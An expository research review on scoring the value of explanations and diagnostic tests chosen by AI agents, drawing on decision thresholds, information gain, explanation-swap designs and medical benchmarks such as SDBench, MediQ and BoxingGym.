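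In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) derives the same threshold for medical treatments and names Pauker and Kassirer among the first to formalize the problem. Manski points out that a clinician can choose the best treatment by knowing which side of the threshold the probability of illness falls on, without knowing its precise value.

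The threshold also explains why test 1 has value. C starts at 0.2, below the threshold, and rises to 0.4 if test 1 rules out A, which is just high enough to change the repair. If missing C wasted 7 hours instead of 10, the threshold would be 5/12, or about 0.42. Test 1 would still yield a full bit, but its value would be zero because 0.4 would no longer be high enough to change the repair.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended the idea to whether to test at all. A doctor should test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

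Suppose test 2 takes one hour. When C is improbable, the engineer would otherwise make the A/B repair, so the test saves an expected 10*p* hours and is worth running if *p* is above 0.1. When C is probable, the engineer would otherwise make the C repair, so the test saves an expected 5(1 − *p*) hours and is worth running if *p* is below 0.8. If *p* is below 0.1 or above 0.8, the best next step is to start the repair without testing. An evaluation that gives marks only for tests will therefore penalize some good decisions, such as contacting the gas emergency service before the blood result arrives.

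### Looking more than one step ahead

So far each test has been scored as if it were the last. Always picking the test that looks best on its own is called a greedy strategy, and it can go wrong.

Suppose a machine has one fault if the settings on its two control units differ and another if they match. Each setting is equally likely to be on or off, independently of the other, so the two faults start out equally likely. Reading either unit alone leaves them equally likely and yields 0 bits, while reading both identifies the fault and yields 1 bit. A greedy method, which scores only the next reading, therefore gives no reason to begin. A one-step score would likewise give no credit to the explanation that suggested comparing the units, even though that comparison would identify the fault.

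Tang and colleagues found a milder case in a task about planning rides for two vehicles. They measure the importance of a missing fact by its regret, the loss that even the safest plan risks while the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds. A loss of 1 means the plan can't be carried out. A 25-minute limit on rides had a regret of 0 for a planner who knew only the records, but 0.141 for one who knew all the other hidden facts. For an early return time for one vehicle, regret fell from 0.353 to 0.007 in the same comparison. So the value of a question can depend heavily on which questions the planner has already asked.

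Even in the three-fault example, the best first test changes if the engineer can run both. Test 1 takes 0.1 hours and test 2 takes one hour, and a one-step comparison favors test 2, which has a net value of 1.0 hours. But the engineer could start with test 1 and run test 2 only if the fault isn't A. This plan also always leads to the right repair. Its expected testing time is 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 hours, so its net value is 1.4 hours. Starting with test 1 is better because half the time it makes test 2 unnecessary.

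The natural remedy is to score each step as the start of the best plan that the remaining time and budget allow. This is easy with two tests but can be infeasible with many. Golovin and colleagues note that even getting reasonably close to the cheapest plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

They also show how badly greedy choice can do. In one version of their construction there are 1,024 possible faults, each with a ten-digit binary number, and a hidden switch that is equally likely to be up or down. One test reads the switch. Ten others each show whether one digit of the fault's number matches the switch, which doesn't reveal the digit unless the switch's position is known. The remaining useful tests each check for a single fault. Reading the switch and then the digits takes 11 tests. None of those tests has an immediate benefit, so a greedy chooser checks the faults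 one at a time and needs about 512 tests on average. This happens whether it maximizes decision value or bits of information about the fault.

Golovin and colleagues propose a different quantity for a greedy chooser to maximize. The chooser lists every pair of hypotheses that call for different decisions and weights each pair by the product of its two probabilities. It then picks the test expected to break up the most weight per unit of cost. A result breaks up a pair if it rules out at least one member. For the three faults, the pairs are A–C with a weight of 0.10 and B–C with 0.06. Test 2 always breaks up both, for a score of 0.16, while test 1 averages 0.13. With the two control units, reading either one breaks up three of the four pairs, so the chooser has a reason to take the first reading. When each hypothesis fixes the result of every test, this method's expected cost is at most 2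 ln(1/*p*) + 1 times that of the best plan, where *p* is the probability of the least likely hypothesis.

The 1,024 faults are a worst case, built to defeat greedy choice, which seems to do better on ordinary problems. *Project Hermes* (2026), a system for checking health predictions from wearable devices, got 94% as much information from greedy questions as from planning three steps ahead on synthetic data. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) also reports that greedy choice does well on many real datasets, although the theoretical guarantee needs specific assumptions. *Project Hermes* uses the greedy method largely for speed, since planning ahead took more than 30 seconds per question instead of one or two. That delay matters to a user waiting for the next question, but usually not to an evaluator scoring a finished transcript.

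### Greedy questions in simulated patient interviews

Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMedTOD*, tested greedy information gain on medical interviews with simulated patients. Their system updates the probability of each disease after every reply, using a Bayesian network that models how risk factors, diseases and symptoms depend on one another. A language model then uses those probabilities and the conversation to choose the next question. For comparison, they replaced the language model's choice with a formula that picked the question with the highest expected information gain.

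They ran both versions with four language models on 882 synthetic patients from DDXPlus and 197 lung patients from the MIMIC-IV hospital notes. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a case 1 point if the correct diagnosis comes first in the final list, 1/2 if second, and so on.

| Language model | DDXPlus: greedy formula | DDXPlus: model chooses | MIMIC-IV: greedy formula | MIMIC-IV: model chooses |
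|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano 4B | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The greedy formula did worse in six of the eight comparisons, tied in one and did better in one. Without the network, Qwen3 32B scored 0.61 on DDXPlus and 0.58 on the hospital cases, both higher than its scores with the formula.

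Saley and colleagues blame the formula's short-sightedness. That may be part of it, but they didn't test a formula that planned several questions ahead with the same network, so the experiment can't separate short-sightedness from errors in the network. The network tended to be overconfident, and when it diagnosed the DDXPlus cases by itself, it ranked the correct disease first only 38% of the time. A language model that reads the conversation can disregard the network when its output looks wrong, but the formula can't. This would also fit the formula's only win, which came with Nano 4B, the weakest of the four models and presumably the worst at choosing questions for itself.

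All four models are small by current standards, but an evaluator should still check whether more bits per question correlate with better final diagnoses before using bits as the score.

### From a step to an explanation

All of these numbers describe steps. To score an explanation, the evaluator needs to know what the chooser, the person or model that picks the next step, would do with it and without it:

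score(*e*) = *V*(*t*ₑ) − *V*(*t*₀)

Here *e* is the explanation, *t*ₑ is the step chosen after reading it, *t*₀ is the step chosen without it, and *V* is the net value of a step. If the investigation can continue, *V* should include the value of the best plan that starts with that step. A language model's choice may vary between runs, so the evaluator should average over several.

In the three-fault example, suppose the engineer can run only one test, and ignore the time it takes. An engineer who would have run test 1 reads an explanation saying the fault might be C, and runs test 2 instead. The explanation scores 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 hours. It keeps that score even if the fault turns out to be A, because test 2 was the better choice given what the engineer knew. An explanation that names A scores 0 if the engineer still runs test 1, even if the explanation is true.

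Scores can also be negative. If the engineer would have run test 2, but a persuasive case for A leads them to run test 1 instead, that explanation scores −1.5 hours. In bits it would score +0.28, so whether an explanation seems to have helped or done harm can depend on the unit. An explanation that convinces an engineer to skip test 1 and go straight to the A/B repair scores −0.5 hours.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the value of explaining an AI system's output in a similar way. Its "behavioral value" is people's expected performance on a decision with the explanation minus their expected performance without it. In the paper's reanalysis of an earlier study, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI improved people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews by 10 percentage points. In another study, where people judged the sentiment of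 beer reviews, explaining the case for both answers reduced accuracy by 2 points.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't help an ideal decision-maker if it is computed entirely from information the decision-maker already has. An ideal engineer would have thought of C without help. Explanations are useful because real people and models overlook hypotheses or fail to work out what follows from them. The score therefore depends on both the explanation and the chooser, and an explanation may score 0 because it is useless or because the chooser didn't need it.

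To tell these apart, the evaluator can report the room for improvement, which is the value of the best available step minus *V*(*t*₀). *CLIMB* makes a related comparison for questions, dividing the average gain of the questions a model chose by the average gain of the best questions available at the same points. Because the averaging comes before the division, a few turns with almost nothing left to learn can't dominate the result.

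### Bits, decision value or an expert's list

Bits are the natural choice when there is no particular decision to make, as in much of basic science, or when people can't agree on the losses. The evaluator still has to decide how finely to divide the hypotheses, because merging two of them can reverse the ranking of the tests, as in the example of the three faults.

When someone can state the losses, decision value is better because it gives no value to distinctions that make no difference to the decision. The losses need not be exact. For example, test 2 has a higher value of information than test 1 whatever the losses from the two mistakes, because it resolves the only uncertainty that affects the repair. An evaluator who is unsure of the losses can try several plausible sets and see whether the ranking changes. The test costs need the same check, since varying them can change the ranking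 even when varying the losses doesn't.

Planning problems are especially convenient because a program can calculate the best plan with and without each fact. Regret doesn't require probabilities, but it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. Tang and colleagues also paired facts that mattered with "twins", similar facts that left the best plan unchanged. The four frontier models they tested uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins, which suggests that the models were only slightly better at finding the facts that mattered. Without the twins, uncovering half of the important facts might have been mistaken for skill at choosing what to ask.

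Sometimes nobody can list the hypotheses, let alone give them probabilities. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) presents this as the normal situation in open-ended conversations and uses expert behavior instead. It infers from records of real consultations what the expert was trying to find out next, and treats that as the most valuable information to ask for. This assumes that experts have learned to ask efficient questions. They probably have to some extent, but they may also ask some out of habit.

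A list of required steps written by experts rests on a similar assumption. Saley and colleagues object to scoring an interview against a fixed reference dialogue, because asking about fever before chills can be just as reasonable as the reverse. A list should accept any sensible order and any equivalent test. It should also deduct marks, either for listed irrelevant steps or for every step, because otherwise a model can get full marks by requesting everything.

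Lists are most useful for steps that nobody should skip. For the two patients with headaches, experts could require a carboxyhemoglobin test and a warning not to return to the house until somebody has checked the heater. They could then score the rest of the workup by decision value, so that a model can still get credit for finding a cheaper or faster route than the experts did.

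## Separating the explanation's contribution from the agent's skill

Suppose an AI agent blames the two patients' headaches on carbon monoxide, orders the blood test, reads the result correctly and warns them not to go home. The explanation may have led it to the test. But the agent might order the same test for everyone who comes in with a headache in winter, in which case it would have done just as well without the explanation. The attribution problem is that a good outcome can come from the explanation, the choice of test, the reading of the result, prior knowledge or luck, and the outcome alone doesn't show which mattered.

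Subtracting the value of the step chosen without the explanation from the value of the step chosen with it isolates the explanation's contribution only if nothing else differs between the two choices. A comparison of two agents that each explain and act for themselves doesn't meet that condition, because the agent with better explanations is probably better at other things too.

### Prior knowledge and luck

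A model can do well on a test of question-asking without asking anything. In MediQ, an older medical benchmark, a model starts with an incomplete description of a patient and can ask for more information before it answers a multiple-choice question. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* tested Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, with only the incomplete descriptions and then with the full information.

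| MediQ question set | Correct from the opening description | Correct with full information |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD | 69% | 91% |
| MedQA, development set | 60% | 88% |
| MedQA, test set | 58% | 86% |

Asking questions could therefore have added only about 22 to 28 points to this model's score. The model got 61–74% of the questions right in at least two of four attempts, so isolated lucky guesses don't explain the rest. An evaluator who skipped this baseline might credit the model's questions, or the explanations behind them, with answers the model could already give.

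MT-InfoSeek, the same researchers' set of 9,006 tasks, usually groups tasks that share their opening information but have different hidden answers, so a model that always guesses the likeliest answer fails on the rest of the group. A medical version could include two cases with the same headaches and nausea, one caused by a virus and the other by a faulty heater. But viruses are much more common than faulty heaters, so a score on such pairs would measure the model's skill at finding out the cause, not how often it would be right in a real clinic.

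Scores can also vary widely by chance. *ACED-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents acquire and act on causal evidence, includes repeated runs of the same models on the same simulated worlds. GPT-6.1 Sol's "fix rate", one of the benchmark's measures of success, was 50% in the first run, 35% in the second and 46% in the third. Claude Opus 5.5 was steadier, at 39%, 35% and 39%. If an evaluator had added explanations to GPT-6.1 Sol's instructions between the first two runs, the explanations would have appeared to lower its fix rate by 15 percentage points.

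An agent's success can be partly luck, because one fortunate reply can end an investigation early. To limit this, the program that answers the model's questions in MT-InfoSeek's logic and gene-regulation tasks picks the allowed reply that leaves the most possibilities open. This makes the tasks less like ordinary investigations, but the main gene-regulation findings held up in reruns of four models with random replies and with helpful ones.

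### Having enough information and answering correctly

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* also separates gathering information from using it. "Final sufficiency" measures whether the information a model has collected leaves only one possible answer, and "final accuracy" measures whether the model answered correctly. The two can differ because a model may guess correctly without sufficient information or answer wrongly despite having it.

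In the example of the three faults, suppose test 1 has ruled out fault A. The evidence still doesn't distinguish B from C, so an engineer who names C and turns out to be right is accurate but didn't have sufficient evidence. An engineer who runs test 2, sees that it indicates C and then makes the A/B repair had sufficient evidence but chose the wrong repair.

This separation shows that models fail for different reasons in different tasks. On the logic puzzles, models answered correctly when the researchers supplied all the missing facts, so their failures came from not collecting those facts. They often stopped too early, and when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. In tasks based on clinical guidelines, models that asked for the right facts in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they eventually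 had everything they needed.

To isolate how well models use information, the researchers gave different models the same dialogue from completed games of 20 Questions. Stronger models identified the hidden object more reliably. The quality of the questions can't explain that difference, because every model saw the same ones. Prior knowledge still might, since a model that knows more about animals will infer more from the fact that the hidden animal lays eggs.

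An agent can similarly have a good hypothesis but fail to choose a good test. Kuroki and colleagues had language models grade the reasoning of ten chemistry agents on four steps: updating beliefs, saying how the leading hypotheses differ, designing an experiment to separate them, and predicting what each hypothesis implies for that experiment. Weaker agents often managed the first two steps but were less reliable at the last two. Ratings by two researchers with chemistry expertise supported the grades for prediction more consistently than those for experiment design, so the evidence of a weakness in design is tentative. If that weakness is real, a weak agent's results will often fail to show that an explanation is good, because the agent can't turn it into a test.

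### A proposed explanation-swap design

Measuring an explanation's contribution requires keeping the case and the agent fixed and changing only the explanation. Giving one dialogue to several models instead keeps the evidence fixed and changes the model reading it. The design below is a proposal that nobody seems to have run in full.

1. **Stop the case at a decision.** Save everything the chooser would see at that point, including the evidence so far, the available tests, their costs and the remaining budget.
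2. **Fix the chooser.** Use the same model with the same instructions and settings, and start a new session each time so that it can't remember its earlier choice.
3. **Prepare four versions of the case.** Give the chooser no explanation in one, irrelevant text of equal length in another, the candidate explanation in a third, and the true explanation in the last. None of the texts may add evidence that isn't in the case file.
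4. **Remove explicit recommendations.** Delete phrases such as "so run test 2", and keep the claim about what is wrong.
5. **Score the choice before running the test.** Use the same reference belief for all four versions, so that neither a lucky result nor a skillful reading of it can affect the score.
6. **Repeat.** Run each version many times, on many cases and with several choosers.

The irrelevant text is included as a control because any extra text might change the choice, for instance by making the model deliberate longer. For the stopped machine, the filler could describe its delivery and installation, but it should not describe a fault in another machine, because that might suggest a test.

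Deleting the sentence that recommends a test may not remove the recommendation. If the chooser's menu describes test 2 as "shows whether the fault is C", then "the fault might be C" practically names the test. Describing tests by what the engineer physically does, such as measuring the current to a motor, leaves the chooser to work out which test bears on C. The clinic example already requires this inference, because "carbon monoxide from the heater" doesn't name a test. Running a version with the recommendation left in is also useful. If the explanation changes the choice only in that version, the chooser was following an instruction.

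### The three faults as a worked example

Suppose that, without an explanation, the first chooser runs test 1 and a second chooser, which knows the machine better, runs test 2. As before, test 1 is worth 0.5 hours and test 2 is worth 2.0 hours, ignoring the time the tests take.

| Text supplied | First chooser | Score | Second chooser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Test 1 | – | Test 2 | – |
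| Irrelevant text | Test 1 | 0 | Test 2 | 0 |
| Explanation C | Test 2 | +1.5 | Test 2 | 0 |
| Explanation A | Test 1 | 0 | Test 1 | −1.5 |

If the fault is A, the first chooser scores 0 with the true explanation and +1.5 with the false one. An evaluator should therefore treat the value of the best available test as the best possible result, rather than the score with the true explanation.

Averaged over the two choosers, C scores +0.75 and A scores −0.75, but neither figure describes either chooser's result. Evaluations should therefore report scores separately for each chooser, with the average as an extra.

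Real choices will vary from run to run. Suppose that in 20 runs per condition, the first chooser picks test 2 in 4 runs with no text, 6 with irrelevant text and 18 with explanation C. The average values are 0.80, 0.95 and 1.85 hours. Explanation C beats no text by 1.05 hours, of which 0.15 might come from the presence of text and 0.90 from its content. The 0.15 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.2 hours, so it could easily be due to chance, while the 0.90 is nearly five times its standard error. All these runs use one broken machine, so repeating them would not show that the same writer's explanations help with other machines.

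### The closest experiments so far

Researchers have run much of this comparison for a different outcome. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, wanted to know whether a model's explanation of its own answer helps others predict its behavior. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will conclude about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

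normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

One measure of an explanation's contribution is the gain in predictors' accuracy divided by the room for improvement. Across 18 models, 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the room for improvement.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The replacements helped less than the originals, even when the other model was stronger. Since the answer and the predictor stayed the same, the difference had to come from the explanation. About 6% to 15% of a model's own explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the case wrong after reading them. An average gain can hide such cases, so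 an evaluator should also report how often an explanation made the choice worse.

The same normalization works for next steps, with the value of the best test in place of perfect accuracy. For the first chooser, explanation C achieves (2.0 − 0.5) / (2.0 − 0.5) = 1, which is all of the possible improvement. The second chooser has no room to improve, so the formula divides by zero, and such cases need to be counted separately. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which used both people and language models as judges, likewise notes that a gain near zero may only mean that accuracy was already high without the explanation. People remember the versions they have already seen, so a study with human choosers should show each version to different people.

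A baseline can also change while the explanations stay the same. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), after a Llama model was trained to follow its own stated rules, a predictor that hadn't seen those rules predicted its behavior with 78.5% accuracy, up from 73.0%. This is partly why the measured gain from the rules stayed low. Similarly, an explanation that helps current agents choose may score 0 with later agents that choose just as well without it.

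An agent can also undermine the test by ignoring the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as "dentist" and "surgeon". They balanced the samples so that the classifier was wrong half the time, so always giving the correct category would score 50%. On several datasets, models that saw only the task description and category names scored above 70%, apparently because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed accuracy little. One explanation associated "dentist" with teeth and dentistry, and another associated it with professors and scholarship, yet accuracy averaged 71.2% with each.

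Poché and colleagues hid the category names behind labels such as "Class_0", which should force the models to use the explanations. The best-scoring "explanation", however, only revealed which name belonged to which label and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a giveaway as a baseline and testing with several models. When explanations are judged by the next step an agent chooses, the equivalent giveaway is the bare instruction "run test 2". If the agent ignores even that, its scores provide very little information about the explanations.

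### BoxingGym: explaining findings to a novice

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) has one agent explain its scientific findings to another. It includes ten simulated environments, such as a growing population of falcons, a spreading disease and people making moral judgments. A "scientist" model runs ten experiments in one environment, then writes an explanation under a length limit. A "novice" model, always GPT-4o, reads the explanation and predicts new outcomes without running any experiments.

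The score is a standardized prediction error, so lower is better, and always predicting the average outcome scores zero. Gandhi and colleagues compare the novice with the scientist, whose error after ten experiments is a rough guide to how well the novice might do with a perfect explanation. When GPT-4o plays both roles, the scientist's error before any experiments is also a rough guide to how the novice would do with no explanation, although the instructions for the two roles may differ. The table shows the results when the models knew what they were studying.

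| Environment | GPT-4o before any experiments | Scientist after ten experiments | Novice with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon population | 1.95 | −0.57 | −0.65 |
| Spread of a disease | 0.54 | −1.06 | −1.08 |
| Predators and prey | 0.38 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Emotions after a gamble | 1.04 | 1.22 | 0.90 |
| Growth of dugongs | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Students' test answers | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.12 |
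| Moral judgments | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Smaller rewards now or larger ones later | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Survival after mastectomy | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Signal strength from hidden sources | 0.30 | 0.59 | 4.75 |

The explanation clearly helped in the first three environments. In the last four, the novice did worse than GPT-4o had done with no information, although the 4.75 figure varied too much over five runs to mean much. Judging by the middle column, the scientist had nothing useful to pass on in the last three rows, because its own predictions got worse after ten experiments. With the students' test answers, the scientist did learn something, but its explanation didn't help the novice.

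Scientist models with 32 billion parameters also wrote explanations that helped the novice more than those from 7-billion-parameter versions did. The larger models may be better at explaining, or they may have run better experiments and had more to report. An evaluator could test which is true by giving both models the same experimental results and asking each for an explanation.

BoxingGym differs from the explanation swap in two other ways. Its explanation is meant to give the novice new evidence, whereas the chooser in the swap already has all the evidence. The novice also only makes predictions, so the score doesn't measure whether an explanation would have led it to a good experiment. This would be easy to add, because BoxingGym already calculates the expected information gain of the scientist's experiments. The novice could propose an eleventh experiment and be scored on it. Gandhi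 and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark ignores resource limits and uses predefined kinds of experiment, and both limitations would also apply to the novice's proposal.

### What a log of hypotheses can show

In a long investigation an agent may consider a dozen hypotheses, and an evaluator first has to find out which of them the agent had in mind before each test. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, designed the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol to record this. The agent registers each hypothesis with an observation the hypothesis predicts and a probability that it is true. After each test, the agent attaches the result to a hypothesis, states a new probability and gives a reason. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more and refuted only at 0.2 or less. Nobody can delete or overwrite an entry.

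They tried it on questions about which crystal structures a simulation would favor for different compounds, and why. In one run, the agent proposed that a mismatch in size and bonding between two kinds of atom could produce an ordered arrangement even when their charges were equal. This explanation started at 0.45 and rose to 0.83 after two tests. A textbook mechanism fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and the agent's revised version of it fell from 0.58 to 0.18.

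Such a log lets us grade the engineer's interpretation of a result separately from the choice of test. Suppose test 2 on the stopped machine gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If it indicates C, Bayes' rule raises the probability of C from 0.20 to about 0.69. An engineer who logs 0.95 has chosen a good test but read too much into its result. Because the prediction is already on record, the engineer can't later claim to have expected whatever happened.

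Takahara and Mizoguchi compared their agent with one that planned its work without the protocol. Both agents used GPT-5.5, and each was run three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, new evidence led directly to a belief update 78% of the time. Some of this difference comes from the setup, since only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs and instructions to use it. The comparison also measured only the pattern of steps, not whether the protocol led to better answers.

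The agent states the probabilities itself and also certifies that its evidence is trustworthy. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended below 0.5. Takahara and Mizoguchi accept that the agent may have been right about all of them or may not have tested them severely enough. They suggest having a program or an independent auditor check the evidence instead.

Even an honest, well-checked log doesn't prove that a hypothesis caused the choice of test. An engineer's log might read "suspect fault A, ran test 1, confirmed A". Every entry could be true and in the right order even if the engineer would have run test 1 without suspecting anything. An agent may also choose a familiar test and then register a hypothesis to go with it, or a memory of a similar breakdown may have suggested both. In the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent attaches a result to a hypothesis only once the result exists,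 which leaves some room to tidy the record afterwards.

MT-InfoSeek reports that models that named more of the relevant missing facts in their first-turn reasoning were more likely to end with sufficient information, even after adjusting for model type and problem difficulty. Merely noticing that something was missing made almost no difference. Naming a fact plausibly leads a model to ask for it, but a better understanding of the puzzle could also explain why a model does both.

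To find out whether an agent's written reasoning affects its actions, researchers have to change the reasoning and see what the agent does next. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, tested this on Kimi-K3, a model whose reasoning is fully visible. They sampled its next action 16 times with its reasoning from earlier turns and 16 times with all of that reasoning deleted, keeping the record of its actions and their results in both cases. The actions differed significantly in 25.0% of turns on software repair tasks and 37.9% on general tool-use tasks, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

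Earlier reasoning affected the next action in some turns but had no detectable effect in most. Sixteen samples may be too few to detect a small shift, and the model could reason through the problem again before acting, so the deleted reasoning may have mattered more when the model first wrote it. Zeng and colleagues were looking for wasted text, and their measure shows only whether an action changed, not whether it improved.

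*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a scientific discovery system that normally uses its candidate hypotheses to decide which data to collect. Without that component, performance dropped substantially on all three benchmarks. This is good evidence that hypotheses matter to the system as a whole, but it doesn't measure how much any single hypothesis contributes. To measure that, an evaluator could restart an agent from a saved point in its log, replace one hypothesis with irrelevant text, keep every test result, and compare the value of the tests the agent chooses next.

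## Diagnostic tests in medicine: building the encounter and scoring it

An evaluator who wants to know which test an agent would order needs a simulated patient who can take any test, but a published case report covers only the tests that the original doctors ran. Researchers who turn these reports into interactive benchmarks have to decide what happens when an agent orders a test the report doesn't cover, and what makes a good encounter besides a correct diagnosis.

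### Turning a written case into an encounter

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft researchers Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe a widely reported benchmark of this kind, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). They built it from 304 consecutive teaching cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The agent, which can be a person or a model, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, it first learns only that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and has not improved on antimicrobial drugs. At each turn the agent can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the encounter.

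A language model called the gatekeeper (o4-mini) has the whole published case, including the diagnosis, and reveals a finding only when the agent requests it. Under rules that physicians devised, it refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results. An agent that orders "blood work" gets no results until it names a particular test, such as a complete blood count. If one finding would settle the diagnosis, the gatekeeper reveals it only to an agent that orders the exact test for it.

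A second model (o3) acts as judge and scores how closely the agent's diagnosis matches the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five of them. In four of those, they thought the judge had been too strict.

The last component estimates costs by matching each test to a billing code and looking up what a large US health system charged for it in 2023. It adds $300 for each visit, defined as a series of questions that ends when the agent orders a test. The price is meant to discourage agents from ordering every test, and it also represents delay and discomfort. Nori and colleagues report cost and accuracy separately, so they don't have to put a dollar value on a correct diagnosis.

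### Tests missing from the record

In pilot runs, many requests were for details that the published cases didn't contain. The gatekeeper at first answered "Not Available", but this gave agents a clue. A case report mostly contains tests that the doctors thought relevant, so a missing test probably doesn't lead to the diagnosis. In an encounter built from the case of the two patients with carbon monoxide poisoning, an agent that asks for a flu test and gets "Not Available", then asks for a carboxyhemoglobin level and gets a number, can guess the diagnosis before reading the number. Answering "Not Available" also discourages agents from pursuing sensible lines of investigation that the original doctors didn't.

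Nori and colleagues therefore told the gatekeeper to invent a realistic result, consistent with the rest of the case, without revealing that it was invented. A panel of physicians then reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, some with real results and some with invented ones. They looked for hints, premature disclosures, interpretations, and findings from tests that nobody had ordered. They flagged eight responses and, after discussing them as a group, decided that none had leaked the diagnosis.

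This review would catch an obvious leak, but a subtler one can be impossible to see in a single response. A gatekeeper that has the diagnosis may invent textbook results, and real patients often differ from the textbook. The smoker who had spent nine hours away from the heater had a carboxyhemoglobin level of only about 5%, but a gatekeeper might well invent 25% for him. A physician checking that number would see nothing wrong, even though the real result would have counted against the diagnosis.

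Nori and colleagues published one full transcript that marks which results were invented. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. Their system's leading hypothesis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, followed by Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues. The system ordered a blood test for IgG4. The gatekeeper invented a normal level, and the system moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top. It then ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a gene test on the biopsy tissue, and noted which biopsy and X-ray findings would point to Erdheim-Chester disease. The gatekeeper invented those findings, and only the gene result came from the published case.

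The final diagnosis was correct, and the tests were well chosen to separate the hypotheses. But the system changed its diagnosis because of an invented result, and two of the three results that confirmed it were also invented. The transcript is therefore good evidence of how the system chooses tests, but weaker evidence that it would have reached the correct diagnosis with the real patient.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, tested whether invented test results reveal the diagnosis, using records of emergency admissions to a US hospital. They had several models invent laboratory results for patients who had real ones, both with and without giving the models the diagnosis. They then used a classifier trained only on real results to predict the diagnosis from the invented ones. Giving a model the diagnosis raised the classifier's accuracy by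 at most 1.4 percentage points. Gatekeepers that worked from a prompt, as SDBench's does, retained 16–62% of the diagnostic signal in the real results, depending on the gatekeeper and the classifier. Models trained on hospital records retained 70–84%.

Invented laboratory results therefore seem to be less informative than real ones, the opposite of the original worry, but they may still help an agent. Zhu and colleagues separately analyzed 175 patients with conditions that the available laboratory tests usually establish. One agent's top five diagnoses included the correct one 8 percentage points more often with invented results than with real ones. The gatekeeper had changed 61% of the unexpectedly normal results to the typical abnormal result, which may be easier for a language model to recognize. This analysis was exploratory, and the sample was small.

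The study also covered only laboratory results. Biopsies and scans come back as free text, so a gatekeeper can more easily hint at the diagnosis when describing a finding. These results mattered most for the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease. Zhu and colleagues didn't test o4-mini either.

The text that the agent reads at the start had a larger effect. Four language models identified the diagnosis in 25.4% of cases from information recorded at or before arrival, but in 39.7% from a benchmark-style summary of the same cases. Deleting the names of diagnoses left the gap unchanged, because other words, such as "melena" for bleeding in the gut, were just as revealing. Some of the gap may be legitimate, since the arrival records didn't include the history that a doctor would have taken at the bedside. Six agents that could order tests also scored an average of 7.2 points higher from the summaries,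 although their ranking barely changed.

SDBench's openings may have the same problem. The opening for the 63-year-old woman mentions soft-tissue thickening around her heart and blood vessels, which her doctors would have learned from scans. An agent that starts with this information doesn't have to think of ordering the scans.

Other researchers handle missing tests differently. VivaBench, the benchmark from *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, returns a normal result when a standard laboratory value is missing from the case, and "not available" for other missing investigations. The stated reason is to prevent leaks, which is also why Nori and colleagues stopped using "not available". *Safe to Stop?* (2026), which uses emergency department records, reports that no result exists but still charges for the test. This avoids inventing facts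 and discourages ordering tests to fish for clues, but the absence of a result is still a clue.

Each of these solutions has drawbacks. An evaluator could run a sample of cases twice, once with invented results and once with "not available", and check whether the agents' ranking changes. The evaluator could also report how many correct diagnoses depended on an invented result.

### Physicians, single models and an orchestrated system

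Nori and colleagues compared physicians, individual models and the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which a single model plays a panel of five doctors. The results date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
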